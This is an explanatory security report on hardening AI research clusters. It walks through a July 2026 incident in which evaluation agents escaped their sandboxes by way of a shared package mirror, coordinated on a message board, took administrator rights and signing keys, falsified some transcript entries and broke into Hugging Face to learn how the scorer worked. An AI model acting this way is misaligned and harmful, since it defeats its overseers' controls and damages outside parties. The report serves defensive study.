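# Securing AI research infrastructure against model-assisted intrusion: least privilege, removal of shared services and trust boundaries

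## Research clusters and the intruders they now face

An AI laboratory trains and tests its models on a research cluster, which is a pool of machines, storage and supporting services that many jobs share. Each running job, or workload, is a training run, an evaluation run, or a session in which a model works through a task as an agent. In many workloads the model writes code, which the cluster runs in a sandbox, an environment meant to keep the code from affecting anything outside it. OpenAI reported in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that its sandboxes failed in July 2026, and that models under test reached the internet and broke into systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets.

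Model-assisted intrusion is unauthorized access carried out mostly by an AI model. Three engineering measures limit how far such an intruder gets after taking over one workload. Least privilege gives each person, program and credential only the rights its task needs, and cuts standing privileges, which are rights that remain active even when unused. Removing shared services takes away programs that many workloads can call, since an intruder in one workload may use them to reach everything else they connect to. Trust boundaries separate parts of the system that are trusted to different degrees, with a check on every crossing. OpenAI listed all three among the changes to its research environment in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, a post of 18 August 2026.

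### One evaluation run, from launch to result

A researcher might want to test how well a new model can find and exploit software flaws. The test has several hundred tasks, and the model should have a separate computer to itself for each one. The researcher writes a job description (which model, which tasks, how much memory, what network access) and submits it to the control plane, the software that creates, configures and stops workloads and sets their network rules. The scheduler, which is part of the control plane, assigns the job to a host machine with spare capacity.

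The control plane starts a container on that host. A container bundles a program with the files it needs, and the host's operating system gives it a separate view of files, processes and network. Containers on one host still share the core of that operating system, so they isolate programs less strongly than virtual machines do. Before the July incident, OpenAI gave each run its own container with a command line, Python, a browser and a way to install packages, according to its August 2026 technical report.

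The model usually runs outside the container, on servers that hold its weights, the numbers that training produced. Inside the container runs a loop, and *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) describes its steps for agents in general. A control program sends the model the task, and the model replies with a command. The control program runs the command and adds the output to the conversation, and the model replies again. This repeats until the model submits an answer or reaches a limit on the number of steps.

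The model eventually needs software that its container lacks. Letting every container download from the public internet would be slow and hard to police, so laboratories use a package mirror, an internal server that fetches packages from outside and stores them. OpenAI used a self-hosted copy of Artifactory, a JFrog product. Some workloads could also read web pages through a web cache governed by central rules. To use the mirror, a workload presents a credential, which is a password, key or token that establishes the caller's identity and permissions. Many of OpenAI's research workloads shared one credential by design, so the mirror could not identify a workload from its credential alone.

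The last part is the network exit, which determines whether a workload can send traffic beyond its own network (outbound access). OpenAI controlled this separately from the container, so code that takes over the container does not automatically control the rules on its traffic. However, a workload with no internet access can still call the mirror, which needs the internet to work. Security engineers would call this a transitive path, meaning a route to a forbidden destination through a permitted intermediary.

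When the model submits its answer, a grading program scores it, and the transcript and score go to storage. The control plane then deletes the container, but files that the workload wrote to a shared service remain.

### What OpenAI described in 2024

On 5 June 2024, OpenAI published *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI*, which outlined the architecture of its research supercomputers. McKay's *OpenAI Shares Insights on How It's Securing AI Research Infrastructure* welcomed it as a rare glimpse. The clusters ran on Azure, Microsoft's cloud, and used the open-source system Kubernetes as their control plane. OpenAI ranked unreleased model weights above all other assets.

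OpenAI already applied least privilege to workloads and staff. Kubernetes roles limited what each workload could do, and other policies checked new workloads for excessive container privileges and network access before they started. Staff requested access through AccessManager, a service OpenAI had built, which routed each request to an approver. Access to stored model weights needed several approvers, and access to sensitive resources expired unless renewed. GPT-4 suggested suitable narrow roles to people who would otherwise have asked for broad ones, and humans checked its suggestions.

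OpenAI's network blocked all traffic to the internet except to destinations on an approved list, which OpenAI kept short by using private links to cloud services. Some higher-risk tasks ran under gVisor, a layer that adds isolation between a container and its host. OpenAI stored credentials in a key management service. Internal and external red teams, which play the role of attackers, tested the whole setup.

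OpenAI's post covered theft of weights, unauthorized access by insiders and compromised employee accounts. It did not list the model as a possible intruder or discuss the services that workloads share. Both omissions became relevant in July 2026, when the outbound rules refused an agent's direct attempt to reach the internet but the agent then got out through the package mirror. Rules that deny traffic by default can be bypassed through any insecure program that is exempt from them.

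### Why such clusters are hard to secure

A research cluster runs code that a model wrote moments earlier and nobody has read, whereas an ordinary company mostly runs software written by its staff or suppliers. Pirch and colleagues compare the model to a user of an operating system, an untrusted actor whose actions another component must mediate. They were describing agents on people's own computers, but the comparison also suits a cluster well. Distrust of the model must also extend to software outside the container. Since August, OpenAI has required stronger isolation for any software that could be compromised while processing a model's output, including programs that never run the model's code.

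Research clusters also keep changing, so a security review of one goes out of date quickly. In 2024, OpenAI described research workloads as diverse and rapidly evolving, and it allowed exceptions to its security rules where the research needed them and other controls could compensate. Automated checks enforced the expected configuration on every infrastructure change, usually several times a day. Still, OpenAI's 2026 technical report traces accidental gaps to human error, to several seemingly unrelated changes over days or weeks, and to engineers who alter a system without knowing that security depends on it.

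Researchers need access to much of the cluster. Someone debugging a failed training run may want the logs, the data, the saved copies of the model and the machine itself immediately. Broad roles are an easy way to provide that access, but an intruder who takes over a researcher's account, or a program running with the researcher's permissions, gets the same access.

Capability tests add a difficulty that few other industries have. OpenAI ran ExploitGym, the evaluation at the centre of the July incident, without the classifiers that stop models in its products from pursuing high-risk cyber activity, because it wanted to measure the model's maximum capability. The reason is sound, but this approach puts the least restrained version of a model on the laboratory's own machines. OpenAI later found that a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym could drop more than a hundredfold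 when the model ran with ChatGPT's system prompt and surrounding software.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, gave agents internet access during a cyber evaluation so that they would have the tools a real attacker has. In a small number of runs, the agents went beyond their task and acted against real targets. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. By 1 October 2026, when it published *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, it had tightened internet access, added real-time monitoring and reassessed the design of its evaluations, and it could resume most of its work.

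### The model inside and the outsider with a model

In model-assisted intrusion, an outsider may use a model to get in, or the laboratory's own model may act from inside a workload. OpenAI made a similar distinction in *Path to Astra* (2026) between malicious people who use a model and a misaligned model that takes unauthorized actions without a malicious user. It added that a model's unauthorized actions can be dangerous during internal development as well as after release.

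A model inside a research cluster already has access, because the laboratory gives it a computer, a command line, a task and perhaps a credential. It may also attack for reasons a security team would not recognise, as in July, when the agents were looking for solutions to test questions. Dismissal and prison, which restrain many human insiders, do not deter it. Training can help, and OpenAI has some evidence that it does. The company built decoy tests from the hardest ExploitGym tasks to see whether a model would attack the surrounding infrastructure instead of solving the problem. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in July, tried to in 56% of tests without production safeguards; its successor, GPT-6 Astra, never did.

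That result is encouraging, but it covers only one model facing one kind of temptation in a simulation. It is weaker evidence about the cluster, which also houses unfinished models. A research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release carried out most of the July intrusion. OpenAI also reported in its *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra that the model can sometimes evade its internal monitors when testers ask it to commit certain acts of sabotage.

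An outside attacker has to find a way in, avoid detection, and either bypass a commercial model's safeguards or use a model whose weights are public. Booz Allen Hamilton's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) nevertheless cites an espionage campaign, reported by Anthropic in autumn 2025, in which AI did nearly all the work. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*, though part of the increase may reflect victims getting better at recognising such attacks. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC expects AI to increase the speed, scale and efficiency of hostile actors' operations but leave their goals largely unchanged.

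Much of ordinary security practice assumes that attackers have human limits, often without anyone writing this down. Against outsiders, it matters most that attackers are no longer limited to human speed. A company that takes days to repair a known flaw relies on attackers needing longer than that to exploit it, and the NCSC now advises repair within hours. Inside a cluster, faster attacks leave staff less time to respond to an alarm before the damage is done.

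Persistence is more useful to an intruder inside the cluster than to one outside it. A human tester gives up after trying every sensible approach, but OpenAI's agents rarely stopped working on an ExploitGym task. They could also become more likely to take part in the out-of-bounds activity as the task got harder and the run allowed more reasoning. An outsider can buy the same persistence, but pays for every hour of it and risks detection with every probe. The laboratory pays for the inside model's run and already expects strange behaviour from a cyber test.

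The risk also grows with the number of attempts. A security team might accept a single intruder who has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening to find a way past some control. But if a laboratory launches N independent runs, each with probability p of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^N. For a thousand runs at those odds, that is about 63%.

Escape becomes more likely when runs can share discoveries. Suppose that escape takes two separate discoveries, each with odds of one in a thousand, and that a run can make them in either order. If every run has to make both discoveries alone, the chance that any of a thousand runs escapes is about 0.1%. If the runs can leave notes for one another, different runs can make the two discoveries, and the chance rises to about 40%. These figures are invented, and runs of the same model are less independent than the formula assumes,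 but the increase comes entirely from communication. In July, OpenAI's agents communicated through the package mirror across runs that should have been separate. Sharing is less new among outside attackers, because human criminals have always traded tips. But the laboratory had assumed that a thousand of its own workloads would amount to a thousand separate intruders, and the July case showed that they could work together.

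OpenAI concluded that defenders should stop assuming that a sophisticated operation needs continuous human direction, proceeds linearly or is limited by its operators' attention. Agents can combine flaws, credentials and permissions into an attack path that defenders would miss if they assessed each weakness separately.

### How capable the models are

All this matters more now because models, which were middling at breaking into computer systems until recently, have improved. In April 2026 AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a small and weakly defended company network. OpenAI rates cyber capability on its own scale, where High is the level below Critical. It released the first model it treated as High in February 2026, and noted in August that GPT-5.6 Sol was also at that level.

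On 1 September, OpenAI designated GPT-6 Astra as Critical, the first model to get that rating. A model qualifies if it can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or if it can devise and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a high-level goal. OpenAI based its decision on automated benchmarks and on expert-led tests, in which Astra found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and turned them into working attacks.

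Irregular, an outside evaluator, was more reserved. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model averaged 100% success on individual network-attack challenges, compared with 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 100% on finding and exploiting flaws, compared with 85%. The two models were about equal at evading detection, at 52% and 51%. Irregular concluded that Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems but saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Some of the disagreement must come from differences in what each side counts as hardened.

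The newest evidence favours OpenAI's reading. On 1 December AISI published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), which reports the results of its hardest network test so far. Zero Energy imitates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. It has separate corporate, management and research zones, a dedicated workstation for administrators and automated protection on its machines. Its builders did not plant a route for an attacker to find. AISI told the models only to gain administrative control of the research zone. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, GPT-6 Astra in all 11 completed runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol in none.

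Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the median run of GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. According to Anews' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's toughest cyber test in just 5 hours* (2026), the fastest run took five hours and 18 minutes, while researchers had spent five months building the range. AISI thought the results supported the Critical rating for both models.

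The caveats are substantial. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards. No human or AI defenders were watching the network, a Windows feature that protects stored credentials was off, and the range was small, with no cloud services or real users. A configuration mistake also let the models reach internal services that should have been closed to them at first. AISI described this as a position of "assumed compromise", though without login credentials (quoted in Mathur, *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*).

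That mistake weakens the result for a company worried about outsiders, but it makes the test more relevant to a laboratory worried about its own workloads, which start inside the network by design. A Windows office network differs from a Kubernetes cluster, though, so the success rate should not be assumed to carry over.

Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, also warned against taking the test as proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organization, but said it was possible and "perhaps likely" that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own. He expects open-weight models to reach Astra's level of cyber capability during 2027. AISI estimates that these models trail the frontier by four to six months. An outsider can run them on private hardware, where no provider can refuse requests or monitor use.

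## The July 2026 OpenAI incident and the trust relations that failed

Agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July 2026, but the incident inside OpenAI started earlier and ended later. In its technical report of 26 August, OpenAI says an agent first wrote a file to the company's package mirror on 20 April. Agents were still gaining new rights in the cluster on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face announced an intrusion. At each step, one part of the cluster trusted another more than it should have.

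### Notes between separate runs

The first episode that OpenAI describes in detail took place on 8 May, during a training run. OpenAI had unintentionally given an agent an impossible task, which was to complete a spreadsheet from files on Google Drive without internet access. The agent tried to get the files through the mirror, one of the few tools it had. It failed, but left a file on the mirror. On 12 May another agent lacked a file of protein data, reasoned that an agent elsewhere might have a copy, and left a note on the mirror asking for one. Other agents found such notes the next day and started adding their own, creating what OpenAI calls a message board.

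They needed no security flaw for this, because the credential that the workloads shared for installing packages also let each one write files that the others could read. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), an outside inquiry into part of the incident, the mirror's software does not isolate its users from one another.

On 26 May agents reached the public internet through the mirror, partly by using what they had read on the message board. OpenAI still blocked the agents' own traffic, but they found a way to make the mirror send requests for them over its connection.

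The web cache failed in a similar way on the same day. Agents in an unrelated research workload used it to read pages and also to create repositories on Hugging Face, with login tokens that users had accidentally exposed online. They then set up a relay there and ran a web search through it. OpenAI has found no link between this episode and the July break-in.

At about this time, an internal team saw an agent using the message board, along with several cases of forbidden internet access. Metz and Stone's *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* focuses on this early knowledge. On 12 June an agent got a response from an internal interface of the mirror, the first confirmed case of a workload reaching an internal service by this route. By 17 June agents were exchanging messages on a second copy of the mirror.

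### Administrator rights and a missed alert

During an ExploitGym run on 26 June, agents used the shared credential and a previously unknown flaw in an old part of the mirror to obtain an administrator's credential. Within 22 minutes they had created two administrator accounts, and by 29 June they were running commands inside the mirror. The shared credential was supposed to permit little more than installing packages. But the service that accepted it also handled administration, so any workload could gain full control of the mirror by exploiting a single flaw.

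On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about a port sweep, a scan for programs on a network that accept connections. Responders traced the sweep to an ExploitGym evaluation and saw that agents were using the mirror to exchange messages and to get into the network. The on-call staff still advised that the run did not have to stop. OpenAI's report gives no reason. Hostile-looking traffic may have seemed normal in a test of hacking ability. If so, such tests are a particularly bad place to rely on staff to judge an alert. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* lists the episode among several warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on.

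The agents kept their rights for another eight days and lost them only because they overloaded the mirror, which became unavailable late on 4 July. On 5 July responders found an unauthorised account, unauthorised repositories and software that let agents run commands. OpenAI took the mirror offline, revoked the agents' credentials, withdrew the shared credential from new workloads and switched to a rebuilt copy on 6 July. Cyber evaluations resumed the next day.

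According to OpenAI, the leaders who handled the outage did not know that a message board existed or how much the agents' communication mattered. Other staff had seen the board in May, and responders had identified it on 27 June. Without that knowledge, the leaders had a compromised server to repair but no particular reason to think that its clients were working together or would try again.

### Internet access again

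The repair held for less than two days. Three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt mirror failed on 6 July, but one succeeded just after midnight (UTC) on 8 July. That was about three hours after the earliest ExploitGym runs that METR later examined.

Later that day, agents found another place on the mirror where they could write and others could read. According to OpenAI's summary of the incident, writing there required no login, so withdrawing the shared credential had not ended the access. The Hacker News' *OpenAI Agent Used Exposed Credentials Across Four Services During Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports a warning from JFrog, which makes the software, that several flaws it has since repaired could combine into a critical attack if a customer had switched on anonymous access. That setting is off by default, and JFrog advises against using it in production. OpenAI's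 copy of the software evidently allowed some anonymous use, because its chronology records that on 9 July anonymous callers obtained access tokens valid for a year.

Also on 9 July, two agents separately took control of the virtual machine that contained their sandbox. Another workload tampered with the supply of container images, the packaged files a cluster uses to start containers. It got the mirror to store an image from an outside account under the name of a trusted one. A machine that requested the trusted image could have received and run the agent's version instead. OpenAI confirmed the substitution but found no evidence that any workload had used the false image.

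On 13 July, as the break-in at Hugging Face was ending, agents again ran code inside the mirror. This time they took the key the mirror uses to sign administrator credentials. An intruder with this key can make new credentials at will, so deleting its accounts is no longer enough to keep it out.

### Control of a node and a cluster

On 19 July, agents used a publicly known operating system flaw to escape from one of the mirror's containers. They gained full control of the worker node, the cluster machine running that container, and could move from there into connected systems.

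In a separate run that day, agents driven by a different unreleased model found the stolen signing key on the mirror. That model had no part in the theft six days earlier. Earlier agents had left the key, and the code for using it, where anyone could read them without logging in. The new agents used it to make themselves an administrator credential, which the mirror accepted.

Agents also gained administrator rights over a managed Kubernetes cluster that OpenAI rents from a cloud provider. They read 956 secrets from a cloud store, including the mirror's master keys and credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool. They created load balancers, which pass traffic from the internet to machines behind them, and so may have exposed some internal systems. OpenAI says none of this activity against its own infrastructure contributed to the break-in at Hugging Face.

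Much of the intrusion happened between 12:03, when the monitoring tool flagged unusual use of the mirror's identities, and 17:37, when responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs. According to OpenAI's event table, agents read the secrets at 14:43, had control of the node at 15:59 and created a container with access to a host's files at 16:35. They read the secrets 76 minutes before the first recorded control of that node, which suggests that they had more than one way in. The same table shows that agents solved the challenge the evaluation had actually set three minutes before the shutdown began.

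### The failed trust relations and their repairs

| Date (2026) | What the agents gained | Trust relation that failed | Control that would have cut it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12–13 May | A message board across runs | Many workloads shared one credential and could write where others read | A separate identity for each workload, with read-only access to packages |
| 26 May | Internet access through the mirror | The mirror had more network access than its clients and sent requests for them | A mirror that serves only packages already in store |
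| 26 May | Changes to outside accounts through the web cache | A service meant for reading also passed on requests to write | A cache that refuses requests to write and removes outside credentials |
| 26 June | Administrator rights on the mirror | One service handled both package requests and administration | Administration on a separate network that workloads cannot reach |
| 27 June | Eight more days with those rights | Staff let a run continue after it had crossed a boundary | A rule that any such crossing stops the run |
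| 4 July | The ability to disable the mirror | Many runs depended on a server that any of them could overload | Limits on each workload's requests, and separate mirrors |
| 8 July | Internet access and a message board again | The rebuilt mirror could still reach the internet and accepted writes without a login | No anonymous access and no live internet connection |
| 9 July | A false image under a trusted name | Machines would accept an image on the strength of its name | A check of the image's signature before it runs |
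| 13 July | The mirror's signing key | The mirror stored the key that vouches for its own administrators | A separate signing service that never releases the key |
| 19 July | A new administrator credential | Anyone could read secrets left on the mirror, and the stolen key still worked | No anonymous reading, and frequent replacement of keys |
| 19 July | A worker node, a managed cluster and 956 secrets | The cluster trusted its nodes and the credentials stored on them | Credentials that work only for one node's own tasks, and a separate cluster for the mirror |

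Cutting one of these relations would not necessarily have stopped the agents, since they rarely gave up. OpenAI's repairs of 5 and 6 July are the closest thing to a test of this. Blocking the known route to administrator rights seems to have worked, since attempts to regain those rights failed on 9 July and the agents needed a different flaw on 13 July. Internet access and the message board came back within days because neither depended on the shared credential alone.

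Some of the controls also require the defender to know what has happened. OpenAI could not have replaced the signing key in response to the 13 July theft, because it did not yet know about the theft. Only routine replacement every few days would have made the key useless by 19 July. A mirror without anonymous access is a safer remedy because it does not depend on detection.

### The cleanup of 20 July

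OpenAI learned late that its own models had broken into Hugging Face. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer, asking whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. On 20 July, responders following up the 19 July alert found Hugging Face credentials in an outside account that the agents had used for storage. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials in its own response, and had found the address of OpenAI's mirror while investigating.

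In the first hours of 20 July, responders disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages, removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created, and shut down six groups of containers that the models had started. The event table records the creation of only three administrator accounts, two of them on the copy of the mirror that OpenAI replaced on 6 July, so it omits most of the occasions on which agents gave themselves lasting rights.

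The emergency measures were much blunter than the controls in the table. OpenAI blocked ExploitGym from running and at first denied outbound access to every workload in the affected sandbox service. It deleted the workloads' private links to the web cache and cut them off from the mirror, which it later removed from the service. It blocked the creation of internet-facing load balancers. It also required every workload in the service to run in a micro-VM, a small virtual machine with its own operating system kernel, so that code escaping from a container would still not be on the host.

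Because OpenAI could not trust the machines the agents had controlled, it reinstalled the nodes it knew they had compromised and began rebuilding the cluster, the managed Kubernetes environment, the database and the storage. Finding every copy of the prototype model took longer. By 23 July staff had reported that all workloads using the prototype's model family had stopped, but on 29 July OpenAI found and shut down another version that had been receiving little traffic.

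### What outsiders checked

METR, which evaluates frontier models, and Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems that may be misaligned, examined the agents' behaviour at OpenAI's request. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices between late July and mid-August. They took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credit from OpenAI for the analysis. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts with the models' raw reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the main message board.

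Their evidence is strong for 8 to 13 July. METR counted about 1,200 agents on the board, about 700 of which joined the attack on Hugging Face. To check for gaps in the transcripts, the investigators took 100 random messages and searched for the agent that wrote each one. They concluded that the agents in their dataset accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. They also saw agents load altered versions of their test targets into the mirror, but never saw the mirror supply one in place of the original. This fits OpenAI's finding about the false image.

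Evidence from before the rebuild is much more limited. The investigators saw one transcript, from the agent believed to have gained administrator rights first, which confirms that a message board existed on 26 June. OpenAI assured METR that the investigators were missing no critical steps between then and 6 July. Yet OpenAI's chronology places the port sweep, the alert and the first commands run inside the mirror in that period. The assurance may be correct if "critical" refers only to steps that led to Hugging Face, since the rebuild erased the board and the accounts.

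OpenAI set the scope of the outside inquiry, which excluded the May events, the takeover of its infrastructure after 13 July, the effectiveness of its safeguards and the quality of its response. The investigators had no direct access to data from OpenAI's infrastructure and did not see its technical report before publication. The inquiry therefore did not test OpenAI's account of the first internet access, the decision of 27 June, the loss of the node and the cluster, or the cleanup. OpenAI says that CrowdStrike, a security company it engaged, helped to validate key findings, but CrowdStrike did not conduct its own inquiry. JFrog's release notes confirm that its software had serious flaws that an attacker could combine. Much of what OpenAI disclosed is embarrassing to it, so it probably did not invent those details, but it may have left others out.

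Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complained that OpenAI's technical report contains almost no verbatim reasoning from the models and none from employees. The missing employee reasoning matters more for learning from 27 June, because responders had most of the relevant facts that day and decided to carry on. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, noted that OpenAI had not published the exact prompt it gave the agents. METR reports that the instructions told them to use only a specified vulnerability, so a vague task is unlikely to explain the attack.

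METR and OpenAI seem to disagree about whether agents falsified the record of their own actions. OpenAI says no attempt it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors receive. METR found false entries in about 7% of its transcripts. In those transcripts, agents had taken over part of the software that ran their commands and could make the transcript show a different command from the one that ran. All the cases METR found were small, obvious tests. The two statements may refer to different records, but a transcript is weaker evidence when the agent controls a machine that produces part of it.

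METR's method had a related weakness, because it relied on one of the two models in the incident. The transcripts were too long for three people to read, so they left much of the analysis to that model, GPT-5.6 Sol. They found errors in its work and could not rule out that it had misled them. Their counts of agents and messages are probably more reliable than their interpretation of why the agents acted as they did.

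METR and OpenAI largely agree, however, on the agents' motive. METR found that the agents could work out the test answers within hours of meeting on the board. It also found that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, because they expected it to reject answers they had not obtained in the intended way. OpenAI confirmed that its scorer never checked for this. Hiding the answers more carefully would therefore not have removed the agents' reason to break out.

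### What a block on direct internet access could have stopped

In its first public statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) described the test environment as highly isolated, with network access limited to installing packages. Five weeks later it concluded that withholding direct internet access "proved insufficient" when workloads can reach shared services, cloud infrastructure or private links that lead outside.

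The chronology supports this, because the ExploitGym workloads never had direct access and the agents got out anyway. The block on direct access worked as designed, even on 9 July against an agent that already had full control of the virtual machine around its sandbox, but it stopped none of the steps in the table. The message board, the administrator rights gained on 26 June and the outage needed only the connection to the mirror that OpenAI had allowed. In May and July, the agents reached the internet through the mirror's own connection.

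A stricter policy would also have cut off the mirror's live connection and supplied its packages some other way. That would have prevented the internet access of 26 May and 8 July, and therefore the break-in at Hugging Face by the route the agents took. It would probably also have prevented the image substitution and the theft of the signing key, at least in the form they took, because agents brought in material for both from an outside account. Even the takeover of the node on 19 July used published attack code. The agents might have written their own, but that would have taken longer.

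Even under this policy, the agents would still have had the message board, and they would probably still have gained their first administrator rights. Cutting off the internet protects outsiders such as Hugging Face better than it protects the cluster, where agents can still share discoveries and take over shared services. It also leaves open whether someone inside can create a way in from the internet, as the agents may have done with their load balancers.

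The evidence also has a selection effect. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the July evaluations, and only about 1,200 reached the main message board. Some of the others may have tried to reach the internet, been blocked and returned to their tasks, and an incident report would be unlikely to mention them. The July events are good evidence that the block was not enough, but they cannot show how many escapes it prevented.

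## Working out what a compromised workload can reach

OpenAI blocked direct internet access, but a permitted service provided an indirect route. A laboratory can look for such routes before an intruder does by drawing its cluster as a graph, with points (nodes) for machines, services and credentials. An arrow (edge) runs from one node to another if an intruder who controls the first can use the second. Three kinds of edge cover most cases, "can call", "can write to" and "can act as". For example, a workload that installs packages can call the package mirror, and one that holds a credential can act as that credential, with all its rights.

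A workload's reachable set is everything an intruder can get to from it, directly or through other nodes. The computation starts with the compromised workload and adds every node its edges lead to, then every node those lead to, and so on until a round adds nothing new.

Running the same search backwards from the stored model weights finds every workload and employee account that could reach them. *Thinking in Graphs* (2026) describes a similar query for company networks that lists every identity that can reach a chosen asset. Each access edge includes the evidence for it, so a defender can tell a proven route from a supposed one.

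In these terms, least privilege deletes an edge or narrows it, for example from "can write to" to "can read from". Removing a shared service deletes a node and every edge that touches it. A trust boundary leaves the edge in place but adds a check that lets only some requests through.

### An invented cluster of 1,000 workloads

Suppose a cluster, much simpler than a real one, has 1,000 workloads, one package mirror with internet access, and one credential that every workload holds and that can write to the mirror. Counting the internet, there are 1,003 nodes. Each workload can call the mirror and act as the credential. The credential can write to the mirror. The mirror can call the internet, and it can write to every workload because workloads install its packages. That makes 3,002 edges.

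The mirror's edge to the internet is easier to use than its edges to other workloads. The mirror fetches any address a caller names, so any workload that can call it can reach the internet through it. To get into other workloads through the mirror, an intruder has to change the packages they install, which requires write access to the mirror or control of it.

An intruder takes over one workload. The first round of the search adds the credential and the mirror. The second adds the internet and, because the credential grants write access, the other 999 workloads. The reachable set therefore contains 1,002 nodes, which is everything else in the example.

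Making the credential read-only removes one of 3,002 edges and reduces the reachable set to three nodes: the credential, the mirror and the internet. Removing the mirror leaves only the credential, which no longer gives access to anything. The laboratory must then supply packages another way, perhaps by building them into each container before it starts. To add a trust boundary, the laboratory could put a gateway between the mirror and the internet that lets the mirror contact only approved package sites. The intruder can no longer choose an internet address but can still change packages, so 1,001 nodes remain reachable.

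All of this assumes that the mirror works as designed. The last column of the table instead assumes a flaw that lets anyone who can call the mirror take control of it.

| Change | Nodes in reach, mirror sound | Nodes in reach, mirror flawed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,002 | 1,002 |
| Read-only credential (least privilege) | 3 | 1,002 |
| Mirror removed | 1 | 1 |
| Gateway on the mirror's internet connection (trust boundary) | 1,001 | 1,001 |
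| Read-only credential and gateway | 2 | 1,001 |
| Read-only credential, gateway and a signature check on packages | 2 | 2 |
| All three measures, with the unused credential withdrawn | 0 | 0 |

Least privilege changes only one edge and greatly reduces what an intruder can reach, provided the mirror is sound. If the mirror is flawed, the credential's permissions no longer limit the intruder, who can reach everything again. The gateway still works because it sits outside the mirror. The signature check adds a second trust boundary on the edges from the mirror to the workloads. Each workload installs a package only if a trusted builder on a separate machine has signed it. When the mirror is flawed, this check reduces the number of nodes the intruder can reach from 1,001 to two.

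Removing the mirror looks better here than it would in practice, because the example has only one shared service. A real cluster also has web caches, image registries and storage. Whatever replaces the mirror to deliver packages is a new node with its own edges. The count treats all nodes as equal, although reaching one machine that holds unreleased weights may be worse than reaching 999 evaluation runs.

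In August, OpenAI set itself the requirement that no single compromise of a workload or supporting service should be enough for unauthorized access to the internet or to other internal networks. To check this on a graph, a laboratory has to compute the reachable set from every service as well as from every workload. The read-only credential and the gateway together meet the requirement for the internet. But an intruder who starts at the mirror can still reach all 1,000 workloads, so the two measures don't meet the requirement for internal networks if those workloads are supposed to be on separate ones.

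### Several layers and many attempts

A check on an edge can fail, so an edge can also have a probability of being crossed. *When Replay Misranks Vulnerability Patching Rules* (2025) gives an example in which this probability is the likelihood of exploiting a flaw, multiplied by one minus a patching factor and by one minus a detection factor. With invented values of 0.5 for the likelihood, 0.8 for patching and 0.5 for detection, the result is 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.5, or 5%.

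Security engineers justify building in layers by multiplying failure probabilities. Suppose an intruder must get through a sandbox, a set of network rules and a gateway, and each fails in one attempt out of ten. If the failures are independent, all three fail together with probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.001. *The Defender's Window*, by OpenAI president Greg Brockman, describes this sort of protection, in which several independent controls must fail at once before something catastrophic happens. It also lists finding attack paths and overprivileged identities among the jobs OpenAI now gives its models.

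Independence is hard to achieve, though, because one administrator's credential may control all three layers, or they may share a flawed operating system. If there is a 2% chance of a shared cause that defeats every layer, the chance of total failure is 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.001, or about 2.1%. That is 21 times the 0.1% chance if the layers failed independently. Improving each layer so that it failed only once in a hundred attempts would still leave the total at about 2%, so the laboratory would do better to look for the shared cause.

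Under the earlier formula for repeated runs, 1,200 independent attempts (roughly the number of agents on the main message board in July), each with a 0.001 chance of success, have about a 70% chance of at least one success. If the shared cause is a permanent fault that the cluster either has or lacks, adding it raises the figure only to about 70.5%, because either all 1,200 attempts face the fault or none does. If the shared cause comes and goes at random, for instance because someone misconfigures one run in fifty, at least one success is almost certain.

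The 70% figure also depends on the attempts being independent, but attempts by copies of one model are not. Because the copies have the same training, they tend to try the same methods and overlook the same weaknesses, which lowers the chance of at least one success. If there is a 1% chance that the model has a method that works one time in ten, and a 99% chance that it has nothing useful, the average success rate is still 0.001 per attempt, but the chance that any of the 1,200 attempts succeeds is only about 1%. If the model does have the method, however, about 120 attempts succeed. A cluster's resistance to a thousand copies of one model is therefore weaker evidence of security than resistance to a thousand independent attempts, and the next model may have different methods.

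Shared discoveries push the 70% figure up, as in the earlier example of notes between runs. If a defeated layer stays open to later runs, getting through all three takes about 30 attempts on average instead of 1,000. For a cluster like OpenAI's in July, 70% is probably too low. It is more likely to be too high where the laboratory wipes everything a run leaves behind and runs cannot communicate. In either case, the estimate depends on the probability per attempt, and red-team runs can only put bounds on that.

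### How researchers made the graphs usable

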